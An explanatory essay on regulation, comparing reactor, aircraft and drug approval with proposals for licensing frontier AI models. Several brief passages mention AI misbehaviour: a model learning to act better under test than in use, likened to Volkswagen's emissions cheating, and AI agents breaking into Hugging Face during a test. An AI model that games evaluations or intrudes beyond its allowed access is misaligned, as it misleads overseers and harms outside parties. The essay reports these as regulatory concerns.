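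Between 1976 and 1987, the rate at which workers installed steel fell by 40% and the rate for concrete by 50%, while rates in construction generally fell by about 14% over the period the researchers compared. Workers at six plants were unproductive for about three-quarters of their scheduled hours, and 27% of that lost time was due to missing tools and materials, which can hardly be blamed on regulators.

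Other estimates attribute more of the cost to regulation. IFP cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to new rules. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites a 2010 estimate by NRC staff that quality-assurance rules add 15% to 25% to construction costs. Those rules require a record of every weld and cable, and builders usually have to correct any deviation before work continues. The estimates cover different years and different costs, so they can all be roughly right. Together they suggest that regulation was a major cause of rising costs before Three Mile Island and one of several causes afterwards.

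Much of the damage came from the timing of the rules. The number of NRC guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and new requirements often applied to half-built plants. Workers removed finished pipes and concrete, engineers redrew plans, and other crews waited. Some of the new rules were overdue, however. Before a utility proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault, designers had not considered earthquakes.

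### France, South Korea and China

France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000. They cost much less than American reactors and took 2.6 fewer years to build on average. The head of the state utility recalled that when its engineers had a good idea for a plant under construction, they saved it for the next series because "right now, we change nothing". Costs still rose whenever France introduced a new type of reactor, but later plants of the same type tended to be cheaper. France's most recent reactor, Flamanville 3, started 12 years late and cost about four times its budget, according to *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules* (Heikkilä, 2025).

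South Korea is the only country where reactor construction costs seem to have fallen steadily, but the figures come from its utility and have not been independently audited. McMahon reported on an MIT study that put costs in South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, compared with over $8,000 in the West. The MIT researchers attributed the gap much more to project design and construction management than to regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* takes the opposite view and accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying what regulation has cost.

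All these countries follow the principle of keeping radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which critics of the NRC often blame. The principle alone therefore can't explain why American plants cost more.

Heikkilä used a cost model to separate the effect of regulation from other national differences. She compared the same European reactor design at Hinkley Point in Britain and Taishan in China and found that wages and material prices explained most of the difference in cost. Regulation mattered more in her comparison of two Korean designs. The one adapted for Europe cost noticeably more per kilowatt, and much of the difference came from a second containment building and a structure to catch melted fuel. These are modelled costs, but they show that stricter standards can be expensive even when regulators don't change them during construction.

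### One small reactor and two years of reform

The American company NuScale designed a small reactor that factories could build in modules. NuScale said it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the information for its application, according to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*. The application ran to 12,000 pages, with more than two million pages of supporting documents. The NRC says it accepted the application in March 2017 and finished the safety review in August 2020, within the 42 months it had planned. It formally certified the design in January 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

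Much of the $500 million paid for engineering that NuScale would have needed anyway, and the federal government shared the cost. Even with approval, NuScale lost its first planned customer, a group of utilities in the western United States, which cancelled its project in November 2023 after the expected price of the electricity rose by more than half. A newer NuScale design won approval in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule.

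Congress and President Trump have tried to speed up reactor licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly fees for reviewing advanced reactors by more than half and told the NRC to avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 Trump ordered the agency to decide on licences within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the rewrite would run past its original timetable.

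Several of the new rules are already final:

- An optional licensing route for advanced reactors, issued in March 2026, relies more on calculated risk and less on prescribed designs, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
- Since May 2026, applicants that meet certain conditions can use ready-made findings for 100 of 119 environmental issues, as National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) explained.
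- A rule of October 2026 lets companies reuse data from military and Energy Department test reactors, although the NRC must still reach its own judgment, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.
- A rule published in November 2026 sets deadlines for hearings when someone contests a licence, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

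A licensing decision within 18 months would be two years faster than NuScale's safety review. The cost studies suggest that limiting design changes during construction could matter more. Trump ordered the NRC to set clearer limits on when it can require such changes. Congress had not written those limits into law when Pielke discussed the order, so a later administration could drop them.

The Energy Department has also authorised test reactors without an NRC licence. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counted seven new American designs that had sustained a nuclear reaction by November, five of them under the department's programmes. These were brief physics tests, so they show that companies can build experimental reactors quickly but not that the designs can produce electricity safely or cheaply for decades.

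Meanwhile, the NRC is losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. The FDA has also had faster timetables and a smaller staff.

### Why aircraft fared better

A type certificate covers every aircraft the maker builds to the approved design. Boeing had built more than 10,000 737s of all versions by 2018, so it could spread the cost of approving each version over hundreds or thousands of sales. If NuScale had recovered its $500 million from a single 600-megawatt plant, the cost would have been about $830 per kilowatt, or a tenth of Vogtle's cost before interest. Spread over ten plants, it would have been about 1% of Vogtle's cost.

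Reactors can also benefit from repetition, as the US Navy's experience shows. The Navy used one reactor design in 98 submarines and has often controlled its costs despite strict safety standards. Civilian builders, by contrast, assemble most of a large plant on site, with crews who may never have built one before.

Aircraft makers also know early which rules they have to meet, because the FAA sets the certification basis before most of the testing. But fixed requirements have drawbacks. Boeing obtained approval for the MAX by amending the certificate of an older 737, so parts of the aircraft did not have to meet the latest standards. In the nuclear industry, Vogtle's builders had an approved design that turned out to be hard to build, and every departure from it needed further approval. A standard works best when the regulator keeps it stable but can quickly correct mistakes.

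The aviation industry learns faster from its failures than the nuclear industry does. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, investigators can usually work out why an aircraft crashed, and the regulator can order the same repair on every aircraft of that model. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to provide as much evidence, and plants differ enough that each needs its own repairs. Nuclear operators did get better at running existing reactors. American plants produced just over 60% of their maximum output in the 1980s and more than 90% by 2000. Most of that improvement came before the NRC introduced a less prescriptive inspection system in 2000, so the new system can't explain much of it.

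Aircraft have a commercial advantage over reactors that is unrelated to regulation. An airline has no good substitute for a jet on a long route, but a utility that finds a reactor too expensive can burn gas and sell the same electricity.

The public has also been more forgiving of aircraft. Airlines kept buying the MAX after it returned to service, while Italy closed all its reactors after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Distrust makes it harder to relax a rule that has become too strict. The NRC once proposed to stop regulating materials whose radiation was too weak to matter, expecting this to free staff for more serious dangers. Citizens at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the agency shelved the plan.

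## How far frontier AI resembles a drug, a device or an aircraft

The records of drugs, devices, aircraft and reactors are useful for AI only where a frontier model resembles those products. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell, also of Harvard, take up this question in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They stress that premarket approval combines mandatory testing with a veto. The veto improves the testing because a company that needs permission has reason to test as the regulator asks.

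Several conditions let this work for medicines. The FDA knows what the product is and who makes it. It can see the company's trials, and it knows roughly what might go wrong and how to measure it. Few companies could develop and sell a medicine in secret. Carpenter and Ezell found that frontier AI met these conditions poorly in 2024, but thought this could change.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a federal AI regulator that would work much like the FAA, is more hopeful. It points out that developers already work in stages that suit a regulator. Like an aircraft maker, a developer draws up a design, spends heavily on a version it can test, tests it, releases it and then monitors it.

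### What the regulator would approve

A drug is a molecule, and every pill contains the same one, so researchers can combine the experience of thousands of patients. An AI model's developer, by contrast, can train it further or connect it to tools that let it act on its own, and anyone can do the same to an open model. Carpenter and Ezell note that such changes can alter how dangerous a model is. A test of the original may therefore be a poor guide to the altered version, and reports of harm from many versions are hard to combine.

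Models also change quickly. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued against licensing in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They said that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so many audits would be out of date before anyone finished them. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly argues that premarket approval of medical devices suits a fixed object better than a diagnostic program that keeps learning.

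Regulators have partial answers to the problem of products that change after approval. The FAA does not recertify an aircraft for every new part, and since 2022 the FDA has had the power to approve a device maker's planned changes in advance. An AI regulator could likewise review only major changes, but it would have to decide which ones are major. Judging changes by the computation used would spare developers a review for every small correction, but it would miss a change that removes a safeguard and takes little computation.

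The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, would apply the FDA's methods mainly to particular uses of AI. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says that a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for a stated purpose, such as screening job applicants. But it may be impossible to list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model could do. The institute suggests that banking's rules for systemic risk may be a better guide for such models, and it wants developers at least to document them.

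Thierer and Chilson disagree with the institute about how much regulation AI needs, but agree that officials should look at how AI is used. They argue that the agencies for transport, medicine and other fields already have the relevant expertise, and that a single AI agency would have to become "a miniature version of all of government".

This argument is persuasive for hiring software or self-driving cars, but less persuasive for the dangers that frontier laws address, because no transport or medical agency supervises a criminal who asks a general-purpose model for help with a biological weapon.

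What a licence covers also affects how well the rule would hold up in court. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett's 2026 remark about drugs, argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech could amount to an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it occurs. Drug makers can't make that argument against the approval required for a pill. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) predicts that the First Amendment will protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. If courts agree, requiring a licence to release weights would be easier to defend than requiring one to publish research.

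### No agreed measure of safety

If a drug damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably reveal a few cases. Doctors know how to recognise the damage and how serious it can become. Nobody can run a comparable trial to find out how often a model will help someone cause a pandemic.

Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of ignorance. In the first, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. In the second, they can't complete the list. Carpenter and Ezell consider this mismatch perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI.

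Adversarial testing helps, but testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also learn in training to behave better during a test than it does in use, even if no one programs it to. Volkswagen's cars did this in emissions tests because the company had written software for that purpose.

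AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* asks how officials could certify a model as safe when its own developer can't predict when it will make things up. That is a good objection to Hassett's phrase "proven safe", but it doesn't rule out testing for one specified danger, since a model that invents legal cases may still be no help to someone building a weapon. The FDA, similarly, approves drugs that have side effects if it judges that the benefits outweigh them.

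That comparison requires evidence of benefits, which the AI Now Institute says AI policy has neglected. A drug maker claims that its product treats a particular disease, which a trial can check, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model makes few claims specific enough to test. A regulator could measure the benefit of one use, but would struggle to add up the benefits of all uses.

*Certified Safe* concedes much of this. The regulator it proposes would write a list of requirements for each model, as the FAA does for each aircraft. The paper describes two "deep" challenges: writing a complete list and proving that a model meets it. The FAA had decades of crashes to learn from. Frontier models are also young products, and Rogers found that lighter device rules were riskiest for young products.

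### Who bears the harm

A drug's benefits and side effects fall mostly on the patient who takes it. A doctor has usually advised the patient, and an insurer can refuse to pay for a drug that seems useless. The AI Now Institute describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the FDA makes a mistake, and finds little equivalent in AI.

AI can also harm people who did not choose to use it. Employers, banks and police forces use it to make decisions about others, who may not know it. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease, carried out or created with AI's help, would have even less say. In this respect a frontier model is more like a nuclear reactor, which can harm people who never bought its electricity.

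Buyers have less reason to pay for safety when the danger falls mainly on strangers. So the argument that approval increases sales by creating trust is weaker for catastrophic AI risks than for medicines. But the case for some kind of rule is stronger, because competition alone will not reward a careful developer enough.

*Certified Safe* argues that liability alone would probably not make developers careful enough, because victims would find negligence hard to prove and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed the developer's assets.

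### Recall

If a model runs only on computers its developer controls, the developer can withdraw it more quickly than any drug or aircraft maker can withdraw its product. A drug company can stop shipments, but it can't remove pills from people's homes. Anthropic, by contrast, disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer when the government restricted them in June 2026.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, it can't recall the copies, so checking before release matters much more for open models than for closed ones. A developer can switch off a closed model, but the model may already have done damage by then, and a thief may have a copy.

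Once a product is on sale, a regulator may also find it hard to get the company to do the work it promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. An AI law that postponed difficult tests until after release could have the same problem, unless the regulator could suspend a model whose developer failed to run them.

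### Danger before the sale

A model can be dangerous as soon as its developer has trained it, whereas a drug that fails in the laboratory usually stays there and threatens few people. A model's weights are a computer file, and a foreign government that stole the file would have the model without paying to train it. Models can also do harm while they are being tested. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

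*Certified Safe* would therefore have the regulator step in before training. The process would have five phases:

1. The developer says how much computation it plans to use. Only models above 10^26 operations normally go further.
2. The developer describes the model, predicts its abilities and shows that its security is adequate. The regulator then decides whether to authorise training.
3. During training, the regulator monitors progress and settles the list of requirements, while the developer plans a test for each one.
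4. The developer runs the tests. If the regulator accepts the results, it sets the conditions for release.
5. After release, the regulator keeps monitoring the model and can order a recall.

This approach fits the dangers of AI better than a single review before sale, but it gives the regulator more chances to cause delay. Before training, the regulator would have to judge a model that does not yet exist. The proposal also acknowledges that a company might secretly use an unapproved model for its own work.

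Secret training may be easier to catch because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting out data centres could notice it. That advantage may not last. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the abilities implied by its threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the projection is right, a regulator that lowered its threshold to keep up would have to supervise many more developers.

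### Thirty days in the life of a model

How much a delay costs depends on how long the product would have sold. The best model keeps that position for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* says that models often "come and go in just 10-15 months", but gives no source.

If the company behind the drug in the table files for a 20-year patent when trials begin, then spends eight years on trials and review, including ten months on the review, it has 12 years of protected sales left.

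| Wait | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review of a model | Seven weeks as the best model | 61% |
| 30-day review of a model | 10 to 15 months on sale | 7% to 10% |
| Ten-month review of a drug | 12 years of protected sales | 7% |
| Eight years of trials and review of a drug | 12 years of protected sales | 67% |

A 30-day review would take up about the same share of a model's time on the market as the FDA's review takes of a drug's, but a ten-month review could last as long as the model is sold. The FDA's timetable would therefore be unworkable for AI, even if its methods could be applied.

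A developer would lose 61% of its lead only if its rivals did not have to wait. If two companies were due to release their models seven weeks apart and each had to wait 30 days, the first would still lead by seven weeks, and users would get both models 30 days late. Unequal reviews would be more damaging. If the first company waited 60 days and the second only ten, the second would launch a day ahead.

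American law can extend a drug company's patent to make up for part of the time spent waiting for approval, but no law can make up for the weeks in which an AI developer's rival was catching up.

Users, however, usually lose less by waiting for a model than patients lose by waiting for a drug. Users can keep using the previous model and miss only the improvement, while a patient whose disease has no treatment may have no alternative. The reply to Hassett argues that delaying a general-purpose model could still do more harm in total, because it would hold back work across the economy. That is possible if the improvement is large, but unlikely if the model is only slightly better than one already on sale.

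### When slower adoption is better

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a mathematical model of how quickly an economy should adopt a productive but risky technology. In the model, industries can adopt the technology at different times, and society learns about its dangers over time. They found that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

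They also found that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. An example that is not from their paper shows how. Suppose a technology would add $10 billion to output this year, and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Society will find out at the start of the third year. If the technology is dangerous and already in use by then, it will do damage worth ten times the third year's gain.

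- If the gain grows by 10% a year, waiting two years costs $21 billion in lost output. Adopting now risks about $121 billion of damage, or an expected loss of $12 billion, so it is better to adopt.
- If the gain doubles every year, waiting costs $30 billion. But the possible damage is now $400 billion, an expected loss of $40 billion, so it is better to wait.

The example assumes that society can learn the truth without using the technology. If people could learn only from use, two years of waiting would teach them nothing, and starting on a small scale would make more sense. The example also assumes that damage grows with productivity. That is plausible for cyberattacks, because a model that gets better at finding flaws for defenders also gets better at finding them for attackers. It is less plausible for errors that become rarer as models improve.

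Acemoglu and Lensman found that companies adopt the technology at the wrong pace when they don't bear all the damage it causes. Applying the same rule to every industry helps but generally isn't enough to correct this. They tentatively recommended a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular industries, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*. Their work gives some support to slowing down, but it does not show that a regulator should hold back every frontier model for the same period.

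### China and open weights

Foreign drug makers must meet the same FDA requirements as American ones to sell in the United States. According to the AI Now Institute, the agency can put a product on an "import alert" list, and border officials then detain it until the owner shows that it meets American rules.

The United States could impose similar rules on a Chinese company that sold Americans access to its model, or on an American cloud company that hosted it. But it has no practical way to stop everyone from downloading published weights. American developers could be waiting for approval while their customers used an unreviewed Chinese model. The drug industry's record offers little guidance here, because drug makers rarely face a foreign competitor whose product people can download.

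In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models were open. A 30-day wait would use up about a seventh of the average lead and a quarter of the smallest. The gap may have changed since then.

If American developers could work on the next model during each review, their lead would shrink by 30 days only once. If they had to wait for approval before starting the next one, they would lose another 30 days each time, and seven waits would erase the seven-month lead. An approval requirement before training, like the one in *Certified Safe*, is therefore riskier for the American lead than a review before release. But that requirement is also meant to prevent theft, and a single theft could end the lead at once.

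Chinese developers do face checks before release. Since August 2023, a company in China has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. But these rules mostly control what Chinese users see, and they do little to protect an American who downloads the weights.

Carpenter and Ezell warn that strict rules might drive research to countries with weaker ones, and they think common international standards would matter much more for AI than for medicines. They add the encouraging example of drug regulation, where European countries once had looser rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard. China may be less willing to follow, since governments also value frontier AI for its military uses.

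### What the FDA's history still offers

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. They point out that the FDA's powers grew in stages. The 1906 drug law let the government act against most medicines only after they were on sale. By the time of the stricter 1938 and 1962 laws, scientists had developed better trials and statistics, without which those laws would have been much harder to apply.

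They suggest that lighter AI rules could likewise prepare for stricter ones. Regulators would learn from registration and reporting which definitions work and which tests predict real harm. Incident reports would also help, although experience with drugs suggests that a standard reporting system will take many years to build. Countries could try different rules, but their results will be hard to combine if each measures something different.

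According to the AI Now Institute, the need for FDA approval made companies investigate how their drugs worked and hand over what they found, which increased public knowledge of medicines. The institute suggests that an AI regulator could demand similar records about models even without the power to block a model. But it adds that a regulator has the most influence over a company before the product goes on sale.

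One of the FDA's advantages is that drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. This advantage may be even greater in AI, because a frontier developer would submit another model within months.

The drawback of learning gradually is that Congress usually strengthened the drug laws after people had been hurt. More than 100 people died in 1937 after taking a medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and Congress required safety evidence the following year. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that AI's worst harms might be hard to recover from, which could justify stricter rules from the start.
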